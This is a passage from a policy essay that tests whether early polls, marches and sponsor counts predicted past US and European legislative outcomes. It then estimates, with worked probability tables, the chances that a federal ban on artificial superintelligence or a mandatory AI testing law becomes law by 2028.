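| 2019 | 17th of 18 | Very large by September | Senate 0–57, 43 "present" | Yes | No |
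| 2021 | 15th of 19 | Low, during the pandemic | 50 Democratic senators | Yes | No |

Climate ranked low before both the failures and the success, so the ranking had a likelihood ratio of about 1 in this small sample. Climate did not need to rise in the ranking for the law to pass. In early 2023, after it had passed, a Pew Research Center poll still found that only 37% called climate a top priority. The last two rows describe the same law, so they count as one success. The size of the majority was also a poor guide, since Democrats failed with 60 senators and succeeded with 50. In 2021, the useful questions were whether the party would use reconciliation and what Manchin would accept. Nobody could reliably answer the second until eleven days before the vote.

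### What Congress took back in 2025

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a tax and spending law that ended or shortened many of the credits. Senators had just removed the bar on state AI laws from the same bill. The bill had also passed the Senate 51 to 50 under reconciliation, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

| Tax credit | Position under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
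| Rooftop solar and home efficiency | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Clean hydrogen | Only for projects begun before 2028 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Continues to the end of 2032 |
| Grid batteries, geothermal and new nuclear | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
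| Carbon capture | Continues |

In December 2026 a household can no longer claim a tax credit for buying an electric car or solar panels, and a developer starting a new wind farm must get it running within about a year to qualify for one. Much of the support for nuclear power, storage and carbon capture remains, as do the factories that companies built with the law's help and the projects that qualified before the deadlines.

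The law's supporters had expected it to survive because most of the new factory investment went to districts that Republicans represented. The investment protected it only in part. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits, but nearly all of those still in Congress voted for the 2025 law. The credits that lasted longest tended to have the backing of established industries and some goodwill among Republicans. Voters did little to protect the rest. In a July 2023 Washington Post–University of Maryland poll, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the law, so someone who got a cheaper heat pump might never have connected it with the law.

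Whether the 2022 law counts as viable depends on how strictly one reads "last". It falls six weeks short if all of it had to be in force three years after signing, but it could count as viable if some large federal support for clean energy only had to survive a hostile president and Congress. Using reconciliation made the law easier to pass but also easier to repeal, since the other party needed only the same bare majority. A regulatory limit on emissions would have been much harder to repeal that way, because reconciliation excludes changes that affect the budget only incidentally.

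### A goal that changed its form

The 1997 surveys described here asked about petrol prices, utility bills, pollution limits and treaties, but none asked about the policy that Congress eventually adopted. Nisbet and Myers (2007) reviewed more than 70 surveys in *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming*, and two of the main subjects they found were support for action given its economic costs and support for Kyoto. By the late 2000s, pollsters were asking about tax breaks for clean energy, and large majorities liked them. But nobody could have told from the results which policy would pass. In a Pew survey in June 2020, 84% supported tax credits for businesses that capture carbon and 73% supported taxing corporations on their emissions, yet Congress expanded the credits and has never enacted the tax.

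Back-tests for 2019 and 2021 therefore give opposite answers depending on whether the policy tested is "climate policy" or "a carbon price." Pessimists have been right about a national carbon price for almost thirty years, but the federal law passed in 2022 proved them wrong about climate legislation in general.

Substitution may be less useful to supporters of an AI pause than it was to climate campaigners. Every tonne of carbon emissions that a subsidy prevents does some good, so people who had wanted a carbon price got part of what they wanted. Money for safety research or a mandatory testing standard might make AI safer without stopping anyone from building superintelligence. Someone who supports a pause as one way to lower the risk could accept that as partial success. For someone who believes that only a halt will prevent a catastrophe, the closer precedent is the carbon price, which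 campaigners did not get.

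## Checking campaigns that had support and failed

The test ban, the smoking bans and the climate law all passed in some form, which is largely why people still study them. A freeze on nuclear weapons and a ban on handguns also had majority support early on, but both failed.

### Why remembered victories mislead

Histories of campaigns have a selection problem, because a campaign's outcome affects whether anyone writes about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 proposals pass, and that 30 of those 50 had low support at first. Historians write books about half of those 30 but only a tenth of the other 20, because people are less interested in how a popular proposal passed. Of the resulting 17 books, 15 are about proposals that began with low support.

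A reader of all 17 would conclude that 88% of successes began with low support, when the true share is 60%. If 95% of failures also began with low support, the reader would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.93 instead of the true 0.63. Relying on the books therefore makes low support look almost uninformative, and the books also give no base rate.

The failures people remember tend to be proposals that once looked likely to win, because a proposal nobody wanted rarely leaves behind polls, votes or memoirs. Famous victories tend to have looked unlikely at first, so someone who compared them with famous defeats might even conclude that popularity hurts a proposal.

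The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by randomly sampling 53 American protest and reform groups active between 1800 and 1945. Many were obscure, and about half had won new advantages for the people they represented. That is far above the rate at which bills pass Congress, but a group can win something without winning a particular law. The sample also probably missed groups that collapsed within months, because they left too little trace.

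### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Some peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a mutual halt. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982.

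This support depended on the two sides being equal. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a poll in which 72% favoured a freeze, but only 30% would favour one that gave the Soviets an advantage. President Reagan was already telling the public that the Soviets had "a definite margin of superiority", as quoted in Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. Many people also knew little about the campaign. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a Newsweek poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze and 43% had not heard of the movement for one.

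On 12 June 1982, a crowd often estimated at up to a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. If a million people came, the crowd was equal to about 0.4% of the US population and was roughly a thousand times the size of London's AI march in November 2026.

That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures, and nine of the states and all but three of the localities approved them. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reports an average November result of 60% to 40%. Polls had implied about 78% support among people with an opinion. The places that voted were not a representative sample of the country, but the drop resembles the one for background checks. In California, where Reagan had spoken against the freeze, it got just 52%, even though the measure only required the governor to write to federal officials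 (Ballotpedia, *California Proposition 12*).

Congress was less enthusiastic than the voters. The roll calls below come from Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* and *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1982 | Senators sponsoring a resolution | 20 for the freeze, 61 for a rival |
| June 1982 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Rejected the freeze |
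| 5 August 1982 | House replaced the freeze with another text | 204–202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passed an amended freeze | 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate set the freeze aside | 58–40 |

The White House had helped write the rival resolution. It also used the word "freeze", but it let the United States keep building weapons until both countries agreed to cut their forces to equal levels. Senators could therefore tell voters that they supported a freeze and still vote for new missiles.

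The freeze side had 202 votes in the House in August 1982 and 278 the following May. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, reports that the midterm elections removed 26 members inclined to support Reagan, which explains at most a third of the gain. Much of the rest presumably came from members who had preferred the other text but did not want to vote against a popular resolution, especially a weakened one. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the resolution as non-binding and reports that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time.

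Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 of them must have voted for both the freeze and the MX money.

*Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that 34 senators supported the freeze by March 1983 and predicted that Reagan would veto it. In November 1982, an observer who looked at the Senate and the president would have put the chance of a freeze by the end of 1986 at perhaps 5%, which was a better forecast than the optimistic one suggested by the polls, the rally and the ballots.

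Maar gives two reasons why such a popular idea didn't decide the 1984 election. First, politicians took up the slogan and then diluted the resolution. Second, in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered a different remedy to people who feared nuclear war.

### Did the freeze campaign win later?

Wittner thinks the campaign eventually succeeded. In April 1982, soon after senators introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, former officials recall that they needed a credible arms control policy to get weapons money from Congress, which paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles they wanted. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-based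 intermediate-range missiles.

Knowing how things turned out may have coloured officials' memories, but some evidence dates from the period itself. Time magazine reported in 1982 that antinuclear feeling had led the administration to push for strategic arms talks earlier than some diplomatic experts wanted.

Stephanie Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade* (2023) also credits activists with changing policy, but its reviewers disagree about how much it proves. Vivek Thangam calls it a critical correction to the usual history, but says its evidence ranges from solid to circumstantial. Griffith (2025) thinks it exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles rather than freeze them, and he put hundreds of new ones in Western Europe, which he later traded away. Peterson adds that the movement had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign and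 failed to influence policy in his second term.

The timing is also evidence against giving the American campaign much credit for the treaty, because Reagan proposed eliminating the missiles in November 1981, before most Americans had heard of the freeze. He recalled that the idea came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where hundreds of thousands of people had just demonstrated. The freeze campaign more plausibly affected Reagan's language, the start of strategic talks and the number of MX missiles.

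None of these was the halt Forsberg had asked for. Crediting a failed campaign with whatever its opponents later do would leave hardly any campaigns counted as failures and make the base rate of success much too high.

### Sixty years of polling on a handgun ban

In 1959, 60% of Americans told Gallup that the law should ban the possession of pistols and revolvers except by the police and other authorised people. No later poll in the series has found a majority in favour.

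| | 1959 | 1965 | 1975 | 1980 | 1991 | 2000 | 2012 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a handgun ban | 60% | 49% | 41% | 38% | 43% | 36% | 24% | 19% | 27% |
| Have a gun at home | 49% | 48% | 44% | 45% | 48% | 39% | 43% | 42% | 42% |

Gallup's early polls asked about "pistols and revolvers", and its polls since 1980 have asked about "handguns" (Gallup, 2024). But support fell by 11 points between 1959 and 1965, when the wording was the same, and from 38% in 1980 to 20% in October 2024 under the newer wording.

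Gun ownership can't explain the decline in support for a ban, because the share of households with a gun fell slightly. Crime doesn't explain it well either, because support fell both when the murder rate roughly doubled, between 1960 and 1980, and when it more than halved, between 1980 and 2014. A change in beliefs about guns fits better, at least for the later years. The share of Americans who told Gallup that a gun made a home safer rose from 35% in 2000 to 63% in 2014.

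The early majority for a handgun ban had no strong sponsor in Congress. Massachusetts voters rejected a state ban in 1976 by more than two to one. Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, proposed a national ban in 1992, but Congress did not pass it. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down Washington DC's ban and held that the Constitution protects a right to keep a handgun at home. A national ban would now need either a constitutional amendment or a Court willing to overturn that ruling, so it is less feasible than in 1959, regardless of public support.

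Shocking events did not reliably revive support for a handgun ban. Between October 2011 and the days after the Sandy Hook shooting in December 2012, the share of people wanting stricter gun laws rose from 43% to 58%, but support for a ban fell from 26% to 24%. Support for a ban rose from 19% to 27% after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, but it was back at 20% two years later. People alarmed by a shooting mostly wanted milder measures, and people alarmed by an AI disaster may too.

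Campaigners had meanwhile stopped asking for a ban. The National Coalition to Ban Handguns dropped "Ban Handguns" from its name around 1990. By 2011, HuffPost's *Views Might Be Changing Toward Gun Laws Not Actually Up for Debate* said that there was no national effort to take guns away and that Gallup's question belonged to an earlier debate. It is hard to tell whether campaigners gave up because support was falling or support fell because no one was arguing for a ban. Either way, a forecast of support for an AI pause in 2030 has to allow for a fall as well as a rise, even if the majority in yes-or-no polls looks secure now.

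### A proposal that stayed unpopular

Unpopular proposals are hard to back-test because pollsters seldom ask about them and Congress seldom votes on them. Bringing back the military draft was chosen as a test case because pollsters asked about it repeatedly in the 2000s and the House held a recorded vote on it.

Representative Charles Rangel, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to restore the draft in January 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached. He argued that politicians would be slower to start wars if their own families might have to fight. Support for a draft fell from about a quarter of Americans at the time to fewer than one in five by 2007, even though the war had strained the volunteer army. The bill had about a dozen cosponsors and no movement campaigning for it. In October 2004 Republican leaders brought it to the floor to end election-year rumours of a draft, and it lost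 by 402 votes to 2, with Rangel voting against it. He introduced further versions until 2015, but none had reached the floor when he left Congress in January 2017.

All three measures of support were low and correctly predicted that the bill would fail. But the bill was not a typical unpopular proposal, since it got a vote only because its opponents wanted to defeat it, and its sponsor meant it partly as a protest. The choice of starting date also matters, because a draft had been more popular in 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

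### Comparing the histories

The table puts these cases beside the earlier ones, using measures of support from near the start of each campaign.

| Proposal and starting date | Early polls | Early turnout | Early sponsors or votes | Outcome | Years taken | Did the policy match the demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1954 | 71% wanted US tests to go ahead | No significant movement | None, and the president was opposed | Treaty in 1963 | 9 | Partly, as underground tests stayed legal |
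| Smoke-free bars in California, 1964 | Nobody seems to have asked | None | None | In force in 1998 | 34 | Yes |
| European halt on GM crops, 1996 | 33% to 51% opposed GM crops in three countries | Small stunts | Most governments objected to one GM maize | Halt by 1999, until 2004 | 3 | Mostly |
| Major US climate law, 1997 | 73% would pay 5 cents more for petrol | No large march | Senate 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto | Law in 2022, partly repealed in 2025 | 25 | Partly, with subsidies but no general carbon price |
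| US background checks, 2013 | 86% in favour | No mass march | 54 senators, with 60 needed | Failed | None | No |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982 | 72% in favour | Up to a million | 20 senators, with 61 for a rival | Failed | None | No, though other treaties followed |
| US handgun ban, 1959 | 60% in favour | None | No strong sponsor | Failed | None | No |
| US military draft, 2003 | About 25% in favour | None | About a dozen in the House | Failed | None | No |

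In this group, early polls pointed to the wrong outcomes. Three of the four failures began with clear majorities, while the test ban did very badly on the first question pollsters asked. The campaign with the biggest early crowd also failed. This doesn't show that popularity and marches hurt a proposal, because the selection problem applies here too. The freeze and background checks are famous failures because so many people supported them.

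Early sponsor counts did little better, since the freeze had 20 senators when the test ban had none. The measure that best separated success from failure was whether later sponsors and votes showed that the people whose consent the policy needed were ready to give it. By July 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a limited test ban, and officials could count 80 votes in the Senate. In June 1999, five European governments had enough votes to block new GM crops, and in July 2022, Senator Manchin agreed to a climate bill. None of the four failed campaigns secured the consent it needed, though background checks came close.

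This fits the congressional figures, in which reaching the House floor was a far better sign of success than majority support in polls. But it helps a forecaster only late in a campaign, because once the decision-makers are known to have agreed, the result is almost known too.

Eight chosen cases also aren't enough to show that the pattern is real. A worthless measure that picked four of the eight proposals at random would pick exactly the four successes once in 70 tries. But each measure can be read in several ways, using different poll questions, different years, and sponsors or votes in either chamber. Someone who tried 20 unrelated versions would have about a one in four chance of finding one that picked all four successes by luck. This calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample, when most are here because they are well known.

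A sounder test would take a random sample of the proposals made in some past year and record each one's polling, turnout and sponsors before looking up what happened to it. Monroe and Gilens came close to this for polls, and Volden and Wiseman for House bills, but nobody seems to have combined all three measures.

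## Applying the method to a ban on superintelligence

Without such a sample, an estimate for a live proposal must rely partly on judgement, but it can at least show where. This section considers the Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and compares it with a milder proposal, mandatory federal testing of advanced models. The claim to assess for each is that it becomes federal law by the end of 2028. The present bill lapses on 3 January 2027, so the claim also covers any later bill with the same ban and pause.

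### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text sets a higher bar, under which a system has to beat people in most domains. Leading models already match skilled people at many tasks, so under the summary's looser wording opponents could tell voters that the bill bans products they use at work.

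The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, above that figure, so the pause would stop nearly every leading developer's next model. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

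The president would nominate the head of that department, so the length of the pause is hard to predict. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause within months by issuing lenient rules, while one that liked it could take years to issue rules. The ban has no similar way to end, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite it.

### Supporters and critics

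Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The employees who endorsed the bill include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. In a statement of support quoted by Fortune, Scholz said that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the present path. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

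Other members of Congress have asked for milder measures. The day the bill came out, Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, urged an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is closer to testing than to a ban. Common Dreams reported that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill with voluntary guidelines for AI agents on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. According to Roll Call, Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

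The testing proposal has more versions and more sponsors. It covers any law that requires developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal agency, or to evaluators working under federal rules. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would qualify. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would also qualify. It would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to control a catastrophic risk. Such a pause would apply to one model at a time and only after a failure.

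### The votes and the signature

Both proposals need 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature. Neither could use budget reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote rule, because each mainly affects companies rather than federal spending. A testing requirement could, however, pass as part of the annual defence bill.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gives a partial count from that night of 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats. Hashim (2026) wrote the next day in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party could end up with as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need under each set of figures if every Democrat voted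 for it.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, partial count | Republicans needed, highest projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 7 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 70 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 14 | 11 |

Finding four to seven Republican senators to support a testing law looks possible, since Hawley already sponsors one. Finding that many for the ban is much harder, and the ban would also lose some Democrats. The Democrats' announced plans don't include a ban. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists independent testing, liability for AI companies and protection from rising electricity costs.

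The midterms were not a mandate for a ban either. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Those measures were about data centres. By Trahan's count, voters in 10 states decided more than 40 of them and chose limits in all but one.

President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the deadline, so either bill needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, though AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). His remarks on AI have varied. In September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as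 they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

This change of tone helps the testing law more than the ban. Trump could sign a testing requirement and call it a guardrail. He would find it much harder to sign a ban on superintelligence after telling the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light-touch rules. In *Where the candidates stand on AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that when AI executives asked for regulation in September, Vice President JD Vance, a possible successor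 to Trump, said it felt like a "Trojan horse".

### The worked estimate

The numbers below are illustrative. A few come from the studies of polls and bills described earlier, but most are judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

The period from January 2027 to the end of 2028 is almost exactly one Congress, so the base rate is the share of proposals that become law within one Congress. Recently about 1.7% of bills have become law, and 4.1% of House bills did between 1973 and 2002. The estimate for the ban is 2% in the middle case and 1% in the low case, because many of the bills that pass are minor. The estimate for a testing requirement is 8%, because several bills contain one and it could also pass as part of another law.

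For polls, the ban's low value is Monroe's likelihood ratio for policies that lack majority support, and its high value is the ratio for policies that have it, because most people support a pause in yes-or-no questions but it is not most people's first choice. Turnout gets a ratio near 1, partly to avoid counting low salience twice. Testing gets a ratio of 2 for sponsors because Thomas and Grofman's figures imply that a committee was about twice as likely to approve its own chair's bill. Maria Cantwell, who opposed a light-touch bill in September, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Hidden support raises only the ban's high value.

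The lower half of the table covers a policy window. The alarms of July and September 2026 produced no federal safety law, so this half assumes a worse event as the trigger, such as an AI system causing deaths or shutting down a national payment network.

| Input | Ban: low | Ban: middle | Ban: high | Testing: low | Testing: middle | Testing: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
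| Ratio for polls | 0.67 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.1 | 1.28 | 1.5 |
| Ratio for turnout | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio for sponsors | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio for hidden support | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio for the president's position | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Chance of a law without a trigger event** | 0.06% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| Chance of a trigger event by the end of 2028 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
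| Chance that Congress then passes the proposal | 5% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of a signature or an override | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| **Chance of a law after a trigger event** | 1% | 4% | 15% | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| **Overall chance** | 0.3% | 2.2% | 12% | 4% | 23% | 55% |

In the ban's middle case, the base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The five ratios multiply to about 0.2, which gives odds of 0.4 to 98, or a 0.4% chance without a trigger event. After a trigger event, a 10% chance that Congress passes the ban and a 40% chance that it survives the president make 4%. Each route gets half the weight, so the overall chance is

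0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.2%.

The low and high columns slightly overstate the uncertainty, since few people would choose the most pessimistic or most optimistic value on every row. In the middle case, the testing law is about ten times as likely as the ban.

The next table changes one input at a time from its low value to its high value and leaves the rest in the middle.

| Input changed | Ban | Testing |
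|---|---|---|
| Polls, turnout, sponsors and hidden support, all together | 2.1% to 2.5% | 21% to 26% |
| Base rate | 2.1% to 2.4% | 20% to 27% |
| Chance of a trigger event | 1.3% to 3.1% | 16% to 29% |
| The president's position, with and without a trigger event | 1.1% to 3.4% | 13% to 28% |
| What Congress does after a trigger event | 1.2% to 5.2% | 14% to 31% |

For both proposals, the answer depends most on what Congress would do after a trigger event. The measures of support barely change the answer for the ban, partly because of how the table is built. A ban with a finished text, fifty cosponsors and an experienced campaign would stand a better chance after a disaster than one with two sponsors, but this effect is included in the table only through the reader's judgement about Congress. Support gathered now would therefore help the ban mostly by raising the chance that Congress passes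 it after a trigger event.

A viable policy must also last. If a ban had a 75% chance of lasting three years, its middle estimate would fall from 2.2% to about 1.7%.

### Money, companies and China

Polls and sponsor lists don't show how hard the industry will fight. Its money affected the midterms less than many people expected. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

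The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. By the general election, the networks had become cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive general-election race, $4.8 million, on a South Carolina Republican who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

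A senator who votes for testing in 2027 therefore has less reason to fear this money than in 2025, and might attract some of it. But the ban would forbid what the richest donors on both sides are trying to build, so the two networks' spending would probably stop cancelling out. They could also raise far more. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-linked political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

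AI company leaders have also proposed limits. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, is easy to game (Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026).

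These statements make it harder to dismiss a limit on AI's abilities as eccentric. They could also hurt the ban's chances, because a legislator who wants to avoid a hard vote can now point to the companies' own plan, much as the White House pledge gave senators a reason to wait in September. Casar has rejected voluntary commitments, arguing that no other industry works that way. A testing law fits the companies' proposal better than a ban does, since somebody would have to check whether a model was over the limit and whether the safeguards worked.

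Congress can ban superintelligence in the United States without China's consent, but the ban loses votes without an agreement, because some members who fear superintelligence also fear that China would build it first. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls, which addresses only part of that fear. A deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping would remove the most common argument against the ban and might win some of the missing Republican votes. But a deal that set up inspections and left development legal could also replace the ban.

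### Whether there is time for a slow route

By current AI forecasts, there is little time for the gradual route that smoking restrictions took. METR estimated that the length of software task an AI system can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, November 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Another group, Sentinel, has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, *'I was seriously wrong'*, November 2026).

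If the faster forecasts are right, a ban signed in December 2028 could come a year too late to prevent superintelligence, so the deadline would be the end of 2027. A 50% chance of a trigger event over two years implies about 29% over one year. The middle estimate for a ban in 2027 would then be about 1.3%, and lower if Congress needed close to the 17 months it took to act on oil spills. Gradual routes, such as waiting for a dozen states to copy California, would mostly be too slow. That would leave quick ones, such as a law passed within weeks of a disaster, an amendment to the defence bill, or a presidential agreement with China.

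Faster progress also makes a trigger event more likely, since more capable systems can do more damage. These effects work against each other for the ban, and it is hard to say which is stronger. The balance is better for a testing law, because it would still be useful after AI had passed human experts. If progress is slower, a deadline of 2030 becomes relevant again, and by then there would be a new president and another Congress. The change in government would probably help the ban more than any likely change in the polls.

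### What each side gets right

Leicht objects to seeking a pause, whatever its chances. He thinks AI development is in an unusually fortunate position because several private companies lead it, liberal democracies control most of the supply chain, and progress depends on huge data centres that governments can track. He doubts that those advantages would survive a pause. He would instead start with transparency rules, then move to supervised independent testing, and leave narrower interventions for later. The testing law is close to his second step.

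Later events have weakened one of Leicht's arguments. Radical campaigners often help moderates by making them look reasonable, but he saw no moderates offering a gentler version of a pause, and named Mark Warner among the senators who rejected the whole premise. By September Warner had his own bill for a safety board, and Trahan now wants a power to pause individual models. Sanders may deserve little credit for these changes, because the July break-in at Hugging Face came in between. Leicht's warning about who would control an anti-AI coalition has held up better, since the movement's clearest victories in November were over data centres.

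Advocates of a pause would choose numbers closer to the high column. They can argue that a trigger event is likely, that the yes-or-no polls are the right ones to use once a bill reaches the floor, and that Congress becomes far less cautious after a disaster. None of this is absurd, and these assumptions give the ban a 12% chance. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may reasonably campaign for a ban with a 12% chance, or even a 2% chance. Leicht would reply that a failed or badly drafted pause could make milder rules harder to pass.

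Hostile opinion can also slow AI without a federal ban. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that it does so through local restrictions, investigations by state attorneys general and companies' fear of punishment. The data centre votes are a good example. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. The movement behind a ban may therefore slow development even if the ban never passes, though without the safety rules the bill's sponsors want.

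### Other forecasts, and what to watch in 2027

Journalists and analysts have mostly forecast AI law in words rather than numbers. Reuters said in November that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump was president. In the same report Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, called the probability "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could overcome the president's opposition. Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A 23% chance of a testing law is compatible with all three forecasts, which shows how vague they are. They are also about AI law in general, and a forecaster who is optimistic about that may still give the ban almost no chance. The two claims set out here are ready to submit to a forecasting platform, whose forecasts would be a useful check on the table.

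The estimates should change as events come in. The first four rows below come from changing the inputs, and the others are judgements.

| Observation in 2027 | Ban, from about 2% | Testing, from about 23% |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger event worse than the alarms of 2026 | Up to 4% | Up to 35% |
| No such event and no law by the end of the year | Down to 1% | Down to 14% |
| The president says he would sign a testing law | No change | Up to 33% |
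| The president vetoes one and Congress fails to override him | Down to 1% | Down to 6% |
| A committee approves a testing bill with votes from both parties | No change | Up to 40% |
| Ten or more Republicans cosponsor a new version of the ban | Up to 5% | Up to 25% |
| The United States and China agree to limit the most capable systems | Up to 6% | Up to 30% |
| Congress enacts a testing law | Down to 1% | Settled |

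These changes can overlap as evidence. If a disaster in March were followed by ten new cosponsors in April, the cosponsors would deserve less weight than if they had signed in a quiet month, because their support would largely be a response to the disaster. More marches or another poll showing a large majority for a pause should hardly change either number, unless Republican legislators begin to act on them.

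If Congress passed a testing law, it would probably not then pass a ban before the end of 2028 (last row), because it seldom returns to a subject it has just dealt with. Over ten years, testing might still be a step towards a ban, because federal evaluators could find dangers that persuade Congress to go further.
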